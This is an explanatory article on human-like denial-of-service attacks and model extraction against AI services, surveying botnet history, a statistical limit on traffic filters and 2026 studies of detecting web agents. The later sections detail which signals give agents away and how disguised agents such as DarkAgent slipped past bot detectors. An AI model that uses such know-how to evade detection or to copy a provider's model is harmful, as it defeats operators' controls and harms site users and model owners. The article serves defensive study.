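# Human-like denial-of-service attacks and model extraction against deployed AI services

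## Two attacks that use only ordinary access

In a human-like denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a service with automated visitors that each behave like a person, until real visitors can no longer get through. In model extraction, an attacker sends many questions to an artificial-intelligence (AI) model that someone else runs and uses the answers to copy the model. In both attacks, the attacker sends only the kinds of requests the service exists to answer, without breaking in or stealing a password.

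Security specialists often classify attacks by the property that the victim loses. Denial of service harms availability, which is legitimate users' timely and reliable access to a system. Model extraction harms confidentiality, which is the protection of sensitive information from people who have no right to it. The inner workings of a commercial model count as sensitive because they are usually a trade secret.

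For either attack on an AI service, an attacker needs only query access, the ability to submit requests to a model and receive its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists query access as the capability behind model extraction and one kind of attack on availability, in which inputs that take a lot of computation slow a model down. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks by outsiders with little or no knowledge of the system the most practical, because these attackers use the same interfaces as everyone else.

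*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, groups disrupted services, ruinous bills and cloned models together as results of letting users run a language model without limits. This grouping is useful to engineers who have to set those limits, but it hides a difference in how the attackers behave. An attacker who wants to exhaust a service has to use a great deal of it at once, while one who wants to copy the model can spread questions over weeks to avoid notice.

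Sources also differ on whether extraction harms confidentiality, because they consider different parties' secrets. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states that extraction does not typically put average users at risk, because it leaves the confidentiality, availability and integrity of AI services intact. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack on the confidentiality of the model, which they file under "privacy", the customary heading in their field. When a rival copies a model, the model's users lose nothing and their conversations stay private, but the company that paid to train it does lose something. Google's analysts agree that the risk falls on developers and providers.

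### The scenarios of 2018

Both attacks appear on the same page of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI company OpenAI, among other places, and the report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years.

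In the imagined scenario of human-like denial of service, "a massive crowd of autonomous agents overwhelms an online service". The agents would click at human speed and move around a website as people do. Legitimate users would lose access, and the attack might also push the target "into a less secure state". The scenario does not explain that phrase, but this could happen if an operator struggling to keep a site running switched off a slow security check. A related danger is well known. In *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that many attackers use denial of service as a diversion while they attack something else on the same network.

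In the extraction scenario, an attacker infers the parameters of a remote AI system by "systematically sending it inputs and observing its outputs". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The heading above the quoted sentence refers to extracting a system's capabilities rather than its parameters. These are different, because a copy may reproduce much of what a model can do without containing any of the same numbers.

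Brundage and colleagues presented their scenarios as illustrations of plausible misuse and said they were not definitive forecasts. They wrote that some might not be technically possible in five years, some might never happen even if they were possible, and others were already happening in a limited form. They did not say which of these groups the two attacks belonged to or give a probability for either.

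Brundage and colleagues also knew of no public evidence of any AI-based attack at the time. The publicly disclosed offensive uses of AI were experiments by security researchers looking for weaknesses to repair. But in a survey that their report cites, 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a large security conference, believed that attackers would use AI within twelve months. The report also cautioned that the traces of a successful attack often do not show whether AI, human labour or simple automation carried it out, and this caution still applies.

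The general statement is now out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that requests code from Google's Gemini model and uses it to download and run more malware. It also describes government-backed groups from several countries that used Gemini to research targets and write deceptive messages. As of February 2026, the analysts had not seen any such group achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale application of generative models". These findings show that real attackers are interested in AI, but they concern malware and deceptive messages, not crowds of imitation visitors, so they don't establish anything about human-like denial of service.

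### How a deployed AI service works

Both attacks depend on the way companies sell access to AI models. A large language model is a program with billions of weights, which the provider keeps on its own machines and never gives to customers. People use the model through a chat window on a web page, and other programs use it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving answers. A travel company's booking assistant, for example, may be a simple program that passes each customer's question through an API to a model in someone else's data centre.

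When a request arrives, the service checks which account sent it and whether that account is within its limits. It then divides the text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. The model uses these tokens to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The service picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 runs. The runs use expensive processors shared by many customers, so a long answer for one customer leaves less capacity for the others.

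Providers control this use mainly by billing for it, commonly per input and output token, and by setting rate limits, which cap how much one account may send in a given period. An API customer might be allowed a few hundred requests a minute and receive an error message after that.

An attacker can try to make an AI service unavailable by sending requests that take a lot of computation to answer. A web server can often answer a visitor by sending a stored page, which takes very little work, but a model has to compute each new answer, and some answers take far more computation than others. Attackers can also run up the bill for a pay-per-use service until whoever pays for it can no longer afford it, even if the service never goes down. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet".

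Every answer an AI service gives reveals a little about its model, which helps anyone trying to copy it. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, describes an attacker who faces no rate limits, collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs, and uses them to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate.

Brundage and colleagues called this way of selling AI central access licensing and saw it as a safeguard. A provider that keeps the technology on its own machines can forbid malicious use in its terms and limit the speed of use, which makes some large-scale abuse uneconomical. But they noted that bad actors might still get the underlying technology through extraction. If they were right, extraction threatens this safeguard as well as the provider's investment, because the copy runs on the attacker's machines,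 where the provider can't enforce its limits or terms.

### Denial of service, botnets and sessions

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its users by exhausting something it needs, such as bandwidth, computing time or money. In a SYN flood, an old example that CISA describes, the attacker's computer requests connections from a server but never finishes opening them. The server reserves a place for each unfinished connection, and enough of them leave no places for anyone else.

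A distributed denial-of-service attack does this from many machines at once, which multiplies the traffic and makes its origin harder to trace. The machines often form a botnet, which is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Someone who never changed the default password on an internet-connected camera may be contributing to an attack without knowing it. Some operators rent out their botnets, so a customer with no technical skill can order an attack.

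CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), written with the FBI and a centre that serves state and local governments, divides the techniques into three types. Volume-based attacks fill the target's connection with traffic. Protocol-based attacks, such as the SYN flood, abuse the rules computers use to connect. Application-layer attacks use up the processing power of the website or program itself. Attackers can combine all three. Human-like denial of service is an application-layer attack, because a visitor can only seem human to a program that sees what visitors do.

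An attack at that level need not be large. OWASP's archived page *Application Denial of Service* gives the example of a message board that starts several database queries whenever an anonymous visitor requests a page. The board can open only a limited number of database connections, so an attacker who requests enough pages can take all of them and shut out other readers, even though the network has plenty of spare capacity. OWASP's *OAT-015 Denial of Service* covers attacks in which the usage "may resemble legitimate application usage" and includes human and financial resources among the things an attacker can exhaust. An attacker could therefore also put a help desk out of service by keeping its staff busy with invented customers.

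Website owners often report a denial-of-service attack when, according to OWASP, the outage is a side effect of heavy automated use for some other purpose. For example, a program that copies a shop's whole price list every few minutes may bring down the shop's website even though nobody intended it.

The session, one visitor's connected series of requests, is the natural unit for judging whether a visitor is human. A shopper who opens the home page, searches for boots, looks at three pairs and pays has produced one session, even though the browser sent dozens of requests. A single request reveals little about its sender, but a session has an order, a pace and an apparent purpose, which a human-like attacker has to imitate.

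A detector is a program that decides, from such evidence, whether a session is legitimate. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users or sessions that it flags. Even a low rate can be very damaging. Suppose a shop receives a million human sessions and 10,000 automated ones in a day, and its detector catches 90% of the automated sessions with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the shop blocks every flagged session, it stops 9,000 automated sessions and 10,000 human ones. The owner may well decide that the defence costs more than the attack, and the trade-off gets worse as automated visitors look more like people.

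### New in kind, or only cheaper?

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change security in three ways. It could expand existing threats by letting more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. It could introduce new threats, either because AI can do things that people could not practically do or because AI systems have exploitable weaknesses of their own. And it could change the typical attack, making it more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. One question about human-like denial of service and model extraction is whether AI made them new threats or only expanded old ones.

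Human-like denial of service may be hard to classify as either a cheaper version of an existing attack or a new one. Attackers exhausted websites long before they had AI, and anyone with enough money could in principle hire a crowd of people to click, but hiring a hundred thousand people to keep a shop's website busy would be too expensive to be practical. Brundage and colleagues observed that attackers often have to choose between scale and quality, and that AI weakens this trade-off. For example, a fraudulent email could be either generic and sent to millions or carefully tailored to one person. If the same holds for visitors to a website, a large enough fall in cost would make practical an attack that was previously possible only in theory.

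Model extraction is new in the sense that it could not have existed before there were AI models worth copying. But the attacker's own use of AI may be quite ordinary, since training one model on the outputs of another is a standard technique with many legitimate uses.

The other question is how far each scenario has come true. Human-like denial of service would be fully confirmed if enough automated visitors passed for people to bring down a real service. Full confirmation of extraction would require someone to recover a deployed model's parameters, or at least its abilities, from its answers alone. The evidence will be better for extraction, because a provider that suspects copying has a record of the questions and the accounts that sent them. A perfect imitation of a human crowd would look to its victim like ordinary heavy traffic, so a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that this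 attack has not happened than it would be for most other attacks.

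## Why traffic that looks human is hard to block

A human-like denial-of-service attack uses automated sessions, each of which looks like an ordinary visit when viewed alone, to try to make the service unavailable.

Other kinds of overload fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A flood of raw traffic contains data no browser would send, and equipment in front of the website can often discard it without analysing visitors' behaviour. In a slow-connection attack, the attacker opens many connections and sends each request a few characters at a time, so the server keeps waiting for the rest. This takes very little traffic, but nobody browses that way. Scrapers, which copy a site's content, may browse like people to avoid detection, but their operators need the site to stay up.

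A flash crowd, the sudden surge of real visitors that follows a big news story, is the hardest traffic to tell apart from an attack. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) defines the difference as whether the requests are legitimate, but adds that this "does not help in distinguishing between the two automatically". Servers receive no information about why a request was sent. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) describes the malicious requests in attacks that mimic flash crowds as differing from legitimate ones "in intent but not in content".

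### Protesters, paid clickers and shopping assistants

If thousands of people protest against a ministry by reloading its home page until it goes down, they intend the outage, so this is denial of service rather than a flash crowd. It is not human-like denial of service, because people run the sessions. If the organisers hand out a script that does the reloading, the sessions are automated, and whether the attack counts as human-like depends on how the script behaves. A script that reloads one page every second for an hour would not count, because visitors don't behave that way.

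Paid human clickers fall outside the definition for the same reason, although the website's owner would notice no difference. Kandula and colleagues had to assume that attackers would not use them, because their defence gave visitors a visual puzzle that programs of the time could not solve. It would have failed against an attacker with enough people to solve puzzles all day. A mixture of people and programs is more realistic. Oikonomou and Mirkovic (2009), in *Modeling Human Behavior for Defense against Flash-Crowd Attacks*, point out that an attacker can solve the puzzles by hand on a few bots and then start the attack. Programs run those sessions from then on, so the sessions fall within the definition.

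Suppose a shop announces a sale and thousands of customers each send an AI assistant to buy something. The automated sessions may look human and may take the shop's site down, though nobody intends that. This is a flash crowd made up of programs instead of people. A shop that accepts AI assistants can no longer treat automation as a sign of attack, so an attacker only has to imitate an assistant, which may be easier than imitating a person.

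Criminals can also overload a site without meaning to. The Register (2012) reported that machines in the Pushdo botnet were sending bogus requests to around 300 websites, mostly small ones, to camouflage their messages to the servers that controlled them. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at the security company Dell SecureWorks, said that the requests were overwhelming some small sites. This was not strictly a denial-of-service attack, because nobody was trying to take the sites down, but their owners had much the same problem as victims of one. The difference might show once an owner started blocking the traffic, because a criminal who only needs cover can switch to another site and so has less reason to adapt than one who wants a particular site down.

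### A limit on every filter

The case for thinking that good imitation defeats filtering has four premises:

1. A filter decides whether to block a session by its observable behaviour.
2. Human sessions follow some probability distribution P, and attack sessions follow some distribution Q. Each distribution gives the probability of every possible session.
3. Whatever rule the filter applies, its detection rate minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q.
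4. A capable attacker can make Q very close to P.

It follows that no filter can block a large share of such an attacker's sessions without blocking almost as large a share of people.

Premise 3 is a standard result in probability. Let A be the set of sessions that the filter blocks. The detection rate is Q(A), the share of attack sessions that fall in A, and the false-positive rate is P(A), the share of human sessions that do. Then

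Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

where the sum runs over every possible session s. In words, take each kind of session, find the difference between how common it is among attackers and among people, add up the differences without regard to sign, and halve the total. The halving corrects for double counting, since attackers who have too many sessions of one kind must have too few of another. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no session could come from both groups.

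The limit holds because a filter does best by blocking every kind of session that is more common among attackers than among people. Also blocking a kind that is more common among people would raise the false-positive rate more than the detection rate.

Suppose visits to a shop are brief, ordinary or long. Among people, 30% of visits are brief, 60% ordinary and 10% long, while among attack sessions the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. A filter that blocks long visits stops 30% of the attack and 10% of the people. To stop 90% of the attack, the filter has to block ordinary visits as well, which turns away 70% of the people. In both cases, the share of the attack blocked is 20 percentage points higher than the share of people blocked. This gap equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, and no rule based on the length of the visit can widen it.

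If attack traffic and human traffic have the same distribution (Q equals P), the distance between them is zero and a filter can do no better than chance. It blocks the same share of people as attackers, so blocking 90% of the attackers also blocks 90% of the people.

Premise 4 is the most open to doubt, and only experiments can settle how closely web agents (programs in which a language model operates a browser) match people. An operator can also avoid premise 1 by asking visitors for something other than behaviour, such as a payment or proof of identity.

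An operator can also record more about each session. Two groups of sessions with identical patterns of page visits may differ in how the mouse moves between clicks. Recording an extra detail never reduces the total variation distance between the groups and often increases it, so the attacker has more behavior to imitate.

The attacker must also match the whole mix of human visitors. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors click very fast, and the attacker makes every session imitate them to send more requests. Each session looks human, but the filter can stop the entire attack by blocking all fast clickers, which turns away only 5% of real visitors. To avoid this, the attacker has to send mostly slow sessions.

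### What the whole crowd reveals

Even if each session looks human, an operator can see all the sessions together. A site that expects 6,000 requests a second and suddenly receives 30,000, with no news story or sale to explain the increase, is probably under attack. The operator can estimate that about four in five requests are the attacker's.

An operator can tell from total traffic volume that an attack is under way, but not which visitors to block. For example, four in five sessions at a given moment might belong to the attacker. If those sessions follow the same distribution as human ones and run independently of one another, then each session has the same four-in-five chance of being the attacker's, however closely the operator studies the others.

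This reply depends on the sessions being independent, which attackers may find hard to arrange. Ten thousand copies of one program may pause for the same lengths of time or follow the same route through a site, and a group of near-identical sessions stands out even if each of them could be a person's. Start times can also help identify attackers, because anyone who was already browsing before the surge is more likely to be a real visitor. The system that Kandula and colleagues built kept serving connections that had begun before it flagged a possible attack, for up to five minutes. An attacker could get around this by adding sessions gradually.

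Jung and colleagues also found that the networks visitors come from can help distinguish a flash crowd from an attack. They grouped visitors' addresses by network in server logs from two flash crowds, one at a website where viewers played along with a television show and one at a site that published the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. Of the networks active during the surge, 42.7% at the television site and 82.9% at the election site had appeared earlier in the log. The overlap was between 0% and 14.3% in four logs of requests from machines infected with Code Red, a worm that spread between web servers in 2001. Infected machines also kept sending requests at a fixed rate, while people sent fewer as the site slowed down.

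An overloaded server could therefore turn away visitors from unfamiliar networks first. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that this is unfair to people on small networks, whose neighbours are less likely to have visited before. The evidence is also thin, since the four logs held between 28 and 192 attack requests each, and the worm did not imitate a human visitor. An attacker can easily make a bot slow down when the site does, but would find it harder to obtain machines on the right networks, because websites don't publish where their regular visitors come from.

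### The price of mimicry

An attacker who imitates human users sends requests slowly in each session, and so needs many sessions to overload a site. Suppose a site can handle 10,000 requests a second and normally receives 6,000. The attacker has to send another 4,000 a second to use up the spare capacity. Forty machines are enough if each runs a simple script that sends 100 requests a second. At a human pace of one request every five seconds, the attacker needs 20,000 simultaneous sessions, 500 times the number of scripted machines.

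An attacker can easily find the 40 machines. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of websites that let visitors write and run programs online. According to the study, an attacker who misused just 32 poorly controlled such sites could send an average of 6 million requests a minute, or 100,000 a second. That is 25 times what the attack in the example needs. But that much traffic from only 32 sites is easy to block.

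The attacker needs at least 20,000 sessions, because at that point the site is full but still serving everyone. Suppose the server rejects requests at random when it has too many, and the attacker wants half of all human requests to fail. Total traffic then has to reach 20,000 requests a second. The attacker has to supply 14,000 of those, which takes 70,000 sessions. If people typically read for 30 seconds between clicks, and the attacker copies that pace, just filling the spare capacity takes 120,000 sessions. The attacker also has to replace sessions as they end. If a normal visit lasts five minutes, keeping 20,000 sessions going means starting 240,000 an hour, and reusing the same addresses too often would look suspicious.

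Data from Jung and colleagues suggest that one request every five seconds is realistic for a busy crowd. The television site received 6,719 requests a second at its peak, and 34,349 clients (roughly, network addresses) visited during the 100-minute surge. If all of them were active at the peak, each sent a request about every five seconds on average. If some had left, the rest sent requests more often. People probably clicked less often than these rates imply, because server logs usually include the images that a browser fetches automatically. The same calculation for the Chilean site gives one request every 30 seconds.

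An attacker targeting an ordinary website has to choose between a small attack that is easy to recognise and a large one that isn't. How much this protects the site depends on what 20,000 convincing visitors cost the attacker. The trade-off changes if some requests use much more of the service's resources than others, as they do on AI services.

### Botnets that imitated crowds

Researchers were studying this trade-off long before language models could browse the web. Kandula and colleagues described a Massachusetts businessman who paid for attacks on three competitors. The attackers controlled more than 10,000 hijacked machines. When a SYN flood failed, they told the machines to request large image files from a victim's website, which allegedly kept the company offline for two weeks. In another case, attackers brought a server down by flooding its search engine with queries. Each request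 was valid, but a visitor who only downloads large images isn't behaving like a person, so these attacks only partly matched the 2018 scenario.

Kill-Bots, a defence built by Kandula and colleagues, took advantage of the attacker's need to send many requests. When the server became overloaded, it gave new visitors a puzzle. People either solved it or gave up after a few tries, while bots kept sending requests. The server blocked any address that left 32 puzzles unsolved. A bot could avoid the block by giving up as a person would, but then it would stop adding to the load. In tests, a protected server withstood up to 6,000 requests a second without slowing down. The defence relied on bots being unable to solve the puzzles.

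Oikonomou and Mirkovic wanted to identify bots without interrupting anyone. They built three models of human behaviour and asked how many bots an attacker would need to get past each one and send 1,000 requests a second for ten minutes. For comparison, they estimated from traffic measurements that 95% of attacks at the time used fewer than 10,000 bots and 99% fewer than 20,000.

One timing model learned from server logs how often people click, how many clicks they make in a session and how long they pause between sessions. No public logs of flash-crowd attacks existed, so Oikonomou and Mirkovic simulated bots that clicked once every 10 to 60 seconds and paused for one to five minutes after each session. Most false-positive rates were below 0.1% when the model learned from the same site it protected, but higher when it learned from a quiet site and protected a busy one. An attacker using bots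 slow enough to escape detection needed at least 25,000 of them.

Another model used the order in which visitors opened pages. People mostly follow a few popular links, so the model gave each link a probability based on how often earlier visitors had used it, then scored each session by the average probability of its links. Oikonomou and Mirkovic tested it with 10,000 artificial sessions that followed links at random. Every human session scored above 0.05, and 98.06% of the artificial ones scored below that. No bot made more than 47 requests before the model detected it, so the attacker needed about 12,700 bots to send the 600,000 requests.

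The remaining defence was to add links that people cannot see but that a program reading the page's code might follow. If half of the links on a page were traps, a bot would hit one after two requests on average, and an attack would take 300,000 bots. This figure is a calculation that was not tested on bots or people.

These results are consistent with the total-variation argument. A filter can catch 98% of bots and no people only if the total variation distance is at least 0.98, and it was that large because the bots wandered at random. A bot that chose links as often as real visitors do would get similar scores to theirs. Oikonomou and Mirkovic expected attackers to struggle with this, since bots limited to popular routes would have to repeat them unnaturally often. They also stated that their tests would miss bots stealthier than the ones they had generated. Tandon, Palia and colleagues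 later wrote in *Defending Web Servers Against Flash Crowd Attacks* that Oikonomou and Mirkovic's work had shown in simulation that the models could detect "naive" attacks.

The problem still seemed open in 2013. Mirkovic (2013), in a grant summary for a project called FRADE, wrote that no defence was "even remotely effective" against these attacks, although researchers have good reason to stress a problem's seriousness in a grant summary. More recently, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) noted in *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* that AI detectors often report detection rates of 99% on standard collections of traffic, while denial-of-service attacks remain very effective in practice. They attribute this gap to detectors fitting those collections too closely.

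Other researchers worked on imitating human browsing more closely. In *Browsing behavior mimicking attacks on popular web sites for large botnets* (2011), Yu, Zhao and colleagues simulated bots that matched three statistical patterns in human browsing: how popular different pages are, how long people wait between requests, and how many pages they visit. The traffic was realistic enough that they expected statistical detectors to miss much of it. *Next Generation of Impersonator Bots* (2015) dealt with an attacker who has no records of how people use the target site. Its bots chose pages according to a simulated interest and imitated human browsing a thousand times better than bots that crawled at random, although random crawling is a low standard.

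The number of bots still limited how well an attack could imitate a crowd. In *Discriminating DDoS Attacks from Flash Crowds Using Flow Correlation Coefficient*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2012) cited a 2007 estimate that botnets had hundreds or a few thousand machines active at any time. They compared this with the 1998 football World Cup website, which had hundreds of thousands of simultaneous users at its busiest. To imitate a crowd of that size, each bot would have to send as much traffic as many people. Because all the bots ran the same program, their traffic would also rise and fall in the same pattern, even when it arrived by different routes.

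Yu and colleagues measured this with a correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when two streams of traffic have exactly the same shape. For surges during World Cup matches, the coefficient stayed below 0.3 once they had at least 500 measurements. For traffic from a real attack tool, it stayed above 0.86, even when they merged 60 streams with different delays and added legitimate traffic half as strong as the attack. But the tool did not imitate human browsing, so the experiment didn't test the method against good mimicry. Even when the method detects that a surge is artificial, it doesn't show the operator which visitors to block.

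In *Can we beat legitimate cyber behavior mimicking attacks from botnets?* (2012), Yu, Guo and Stojmenovic reported that statistics can hardly ever expose a mimicry attack if the botnet has at least as many active bots as the site has active legitimate users, because each bot then only has to send as much traffic as one person. They argued that botnet owners usually could not meet this condition, and supported the claim with a proof and simulations. In *Fool me if you can* (2015), the same three researchers used a mathematical model of browsing and experiments on real data. They again concluded that detection is impossible when the condition holds, and that finer statistical measures can distinguish an attack from a genuine flash crowd when it doesn't.

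The example site receives 6,000 requests a second. With each person sending one every five seconds, 30,000 people are browsing at any moment. The condition therefore requires at least 30,000 bots, 1.5 times as many as the attacker needs to use up the spare capacity. In their work on correlation, Yu and colleagues called a botnet that could match a flash crowd a "super botnet". They listed time zones, antivirus software and security updates among the obstacles to building one, and did not settle whether anyone could do it.

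## How well automated visitors pass for people

In 2026, several research groups tested how closely automated visitors can imitate people. Ordinary web agents got past many of the filters websites use, but detectors designed for web agents recognised almost all of their sessions. One agent designed to avoid detection did much better. None of the experiments tested a large number of automated visitors at once.

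### What a website can inspect

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence about a visitor into four kinds. Network evidence includes the visitor's address, which may belong to a data centre instead of a home internet provider. Browser evidence is what the browser reports about itself and its computer, such as the screen size. Signs of automation are traces of the software that controls the browser, such as the standard flag many automated browsers set to indicate to websites that a program is in control. Behaviour covers how the visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls. For example, a web agent's pointer may jump to a button without crossing the space in between.

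An attacker has to imitate people in all of these ways at once, and the details have to be consistent. If a browser reports different versions in different places, the mismatch reveals that it is automated, even if either version would be normal on its own.

### Filters that miss web agents

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites behind nine defences or combinations of defences. These included lists of unwelcome visitors, puzzles, a calculation that the visitor's computer had to complete, and free tools from the web security company Cloudflare. The researchers then sent six web agents and six older automation tools to the sites. Two agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. With a different model, Claude for Chrome failed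 one puzzle because it couldn't click the spot it had correctly identified.

The same visits were easy to recognise when network and browser evidence were combined. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of 1,370 visits, and it identified the right kind of visitor in 99.3% of the rest. With network addresses alone, accuracy was only 59.6%, because some agents ran on the researchers' own computers and shared their addresses. Some agents had a "stealth" mode that changed a few details of the browser. This often made them more conspicuous, because the changed details no longer matched the rest.

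These sites therefore let in visitors even though they had enough evidence to turn them away. But the researchers made the study's human visits themselves, on two Linux computers, so the 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how many members of the public the classifier would wrongly flag.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, also recorded behaviour, collecting about 1,000 sessions from each of seven web agents. Five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, and two were open-source projects. For comparison, 56 students provided 546 sessions. The students and agents did the same three tasks on a test website: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum.

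The agents behaved very differently from people. No agent moved the pointer continuously between clicks. Some pasted whole sentences into a text box, and others typed with a few milliseconds between keystrokes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while it used the Windows keyboard shortcut for pasting.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people and tell the agents apart. Its F1 score combines the share of each kind of session it finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. It scored 0.82 using browser evidence alone, largely because several agents used the same browser on the same computer. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 1 using both. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. Schemes that let agents identify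 themselves are voluntary, so they don't stop an attacker.

The classifier also needed about one minute of a visitor's activity before its score levelled off when it used both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. An attacker who sends a request every five seconds gets 12 answers in the first minute.

### Agents and devices the detector has not met

The detector achieved these near-perfect scores on agents, devices and tasks that were also in its training data. A real attacker might use new ones. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training data, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, while the score for both kinds of evidence together stayed at 0.93 or above. Part of the drop may come from the detector confusing one agent with another, which wouldn't help an attacker. Wang and colleagues did not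 test the detector on agents missing from its training data.

Nilforushan and colleagues reanalysed the same sessions using only the technical evidence, not behaviour, and found that their detector did much worse on new devices. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random agent session as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.980 on devices in its training data and 0.618 on new ones. The seven agents had run on only seven devices, so the detector had probably learned to recognise those devices more than automation itself.

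A detector should handle new agents better if it relies on features that all agents share. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features needed to detect agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a browser through a widely used automation program, and compared them with recordings of people solving puzzles and simulated sessions of simpler bots.

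Three of the four detectors trained only to tell people from simple bots accepted between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. Detectors trained with agents as a third category caught every agent. They could do this with just two features, how often the browser reported mouse movement and how much the length of clicks varied. Detection stayed at 100% even in 524 sessions where the agent replayed mouse movements recorded from real people. The automation program still left out signals that a physical mouse produces.

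The software between the model and the browser therefore made the agents detectable. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one model and one automation program, and they expect that agents controlling a browser by other means would probably escape detection. Two features were also too few to separate people reliably from the simulated bots, so a site that used only those features would need another filter.

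### Habits of the model

An agent's behaviour on a website can reveal which model controls it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, assuming the website already knew the visitor was an agent. The agents answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. The easiest model to identify had an F1 score of 96% on one set of tasks, and the hardest had 45% on another. Guessing would give about 7%.

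The best clue was timing, including how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. Random delays made the classifier perform worse, but it largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. The classifier performed almost at chance when the same models connected to the browser through a different program. Training it on sessions from both programs brought its score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

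Shared habits like these could help a site pick out a crowd of agents that all run on one model, but the site would need to watch them for a while. The average score was only 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and key presses, and reached 0.72 after a hundred. An attacker could also use a mixture of models.

In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether a detector could tell agents from people by their touches on a phone screen. They recorded both using 21 apps. The agents swiped in straight lines, their taps lasted almost no time, and they paused for long periods while the model generated the next action. Trained classifiers recognised the swipes of undisguised agents with at least 98% accuracy.

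Disguise worked well against simple rules and less well against trained classifiers. The accuracy of a rule based on tap length fell from at least 98% to between 61% and 64%, where guessing would score 50%. The trained classifiers remained at least 87% accurate. Some disguises also made the agents fail more often at their tasks. In trip-planning apps, the success rate fell from 75% to 15% when the disguise included extra touches during pauses, because these touches sometimes changed the screen in ways the agent did not detect.

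Unlike a company selling an AI assistant, an attacker who only wants to keep a service busy could accept such a loss, because the attacker's sessions don't have to achieve anything.

### A stress test with a better disguise

The agents in most of these studies did little to disguise themselves, which made them easier to detect. In November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues at Simon Fraser University reported tests of DarkAgent, which disguises both its browser and its behaviour.

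DarkAgent reached the page in 71 of 80 tasks (89%) on a benchmark of live websites with commercial filters, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier tool. The comparison is loose because Browser Use, the company that makes the earlier tool, created the benchmark and ran the earlier tests separately. The benchmark also counts a task as a success once the page is accessible, whatever the agent does there.

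The team then tested on its own site which part of the disguise mattered. A detector that combined several methods flagged all 12 sessions in which only the browser was disguised, and all 12 in which an ordinary automated browser imitated human behaviour. It flagged none of the 12 sessions that used both disguises. The sample is small, though, and a detector that catches one in five such sessions would still miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

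The same detector wrongly flagged 2.58% of human sessions in a separate set of recordings. At that rate, a shop with a million human sessions a day would flag almost 26,000 of them and still might not stop DarkAgent.

The classifier from Wang and colleagues labelled all 30 of DarkAgent's sessions as human. But it also accepted some much cruder imitations, because it did not measure the pointer's speed or acceleration. The result is therefore weak evidence that DarkAgent behaves like a person.

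Nilforushan and colleagues trained new classifiers to distinguish DarkAgent's typing and mouse movements from those of real people. The classifiers had ROC-AUC scores of 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for mouse movements. Similar classifiers had scored above 0.99 against earlier imitation programs, so DarkAgent's behavior was much closer to people's but still measurably different. Classifiers trained only on the earlier imitations did no better than chance at detecting DarkAgent, and website operators who have not encountered this kind of imitation may lack suitable training data.

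Timing between actions remained a useful signal. When a form revealed a new field, DarkAgent took 3.3 to 4.2 seconds to react, while people took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds. These figures come from only five agent sessions and six human ones, but such uniform reactions could stand out in a large attack.

### From one session to a crowd

An agent that gets past a filter once may still differ from people in ways the filter doesn't measure, so its success doesn't show that agents can imitate a crowd. To resemble people statistically, agents must show the same spread of behaviour, including slow and clumsy sessions. A human-like denial-of-service attack needs that resemblance across tens of thousands of simultaneous sessions.

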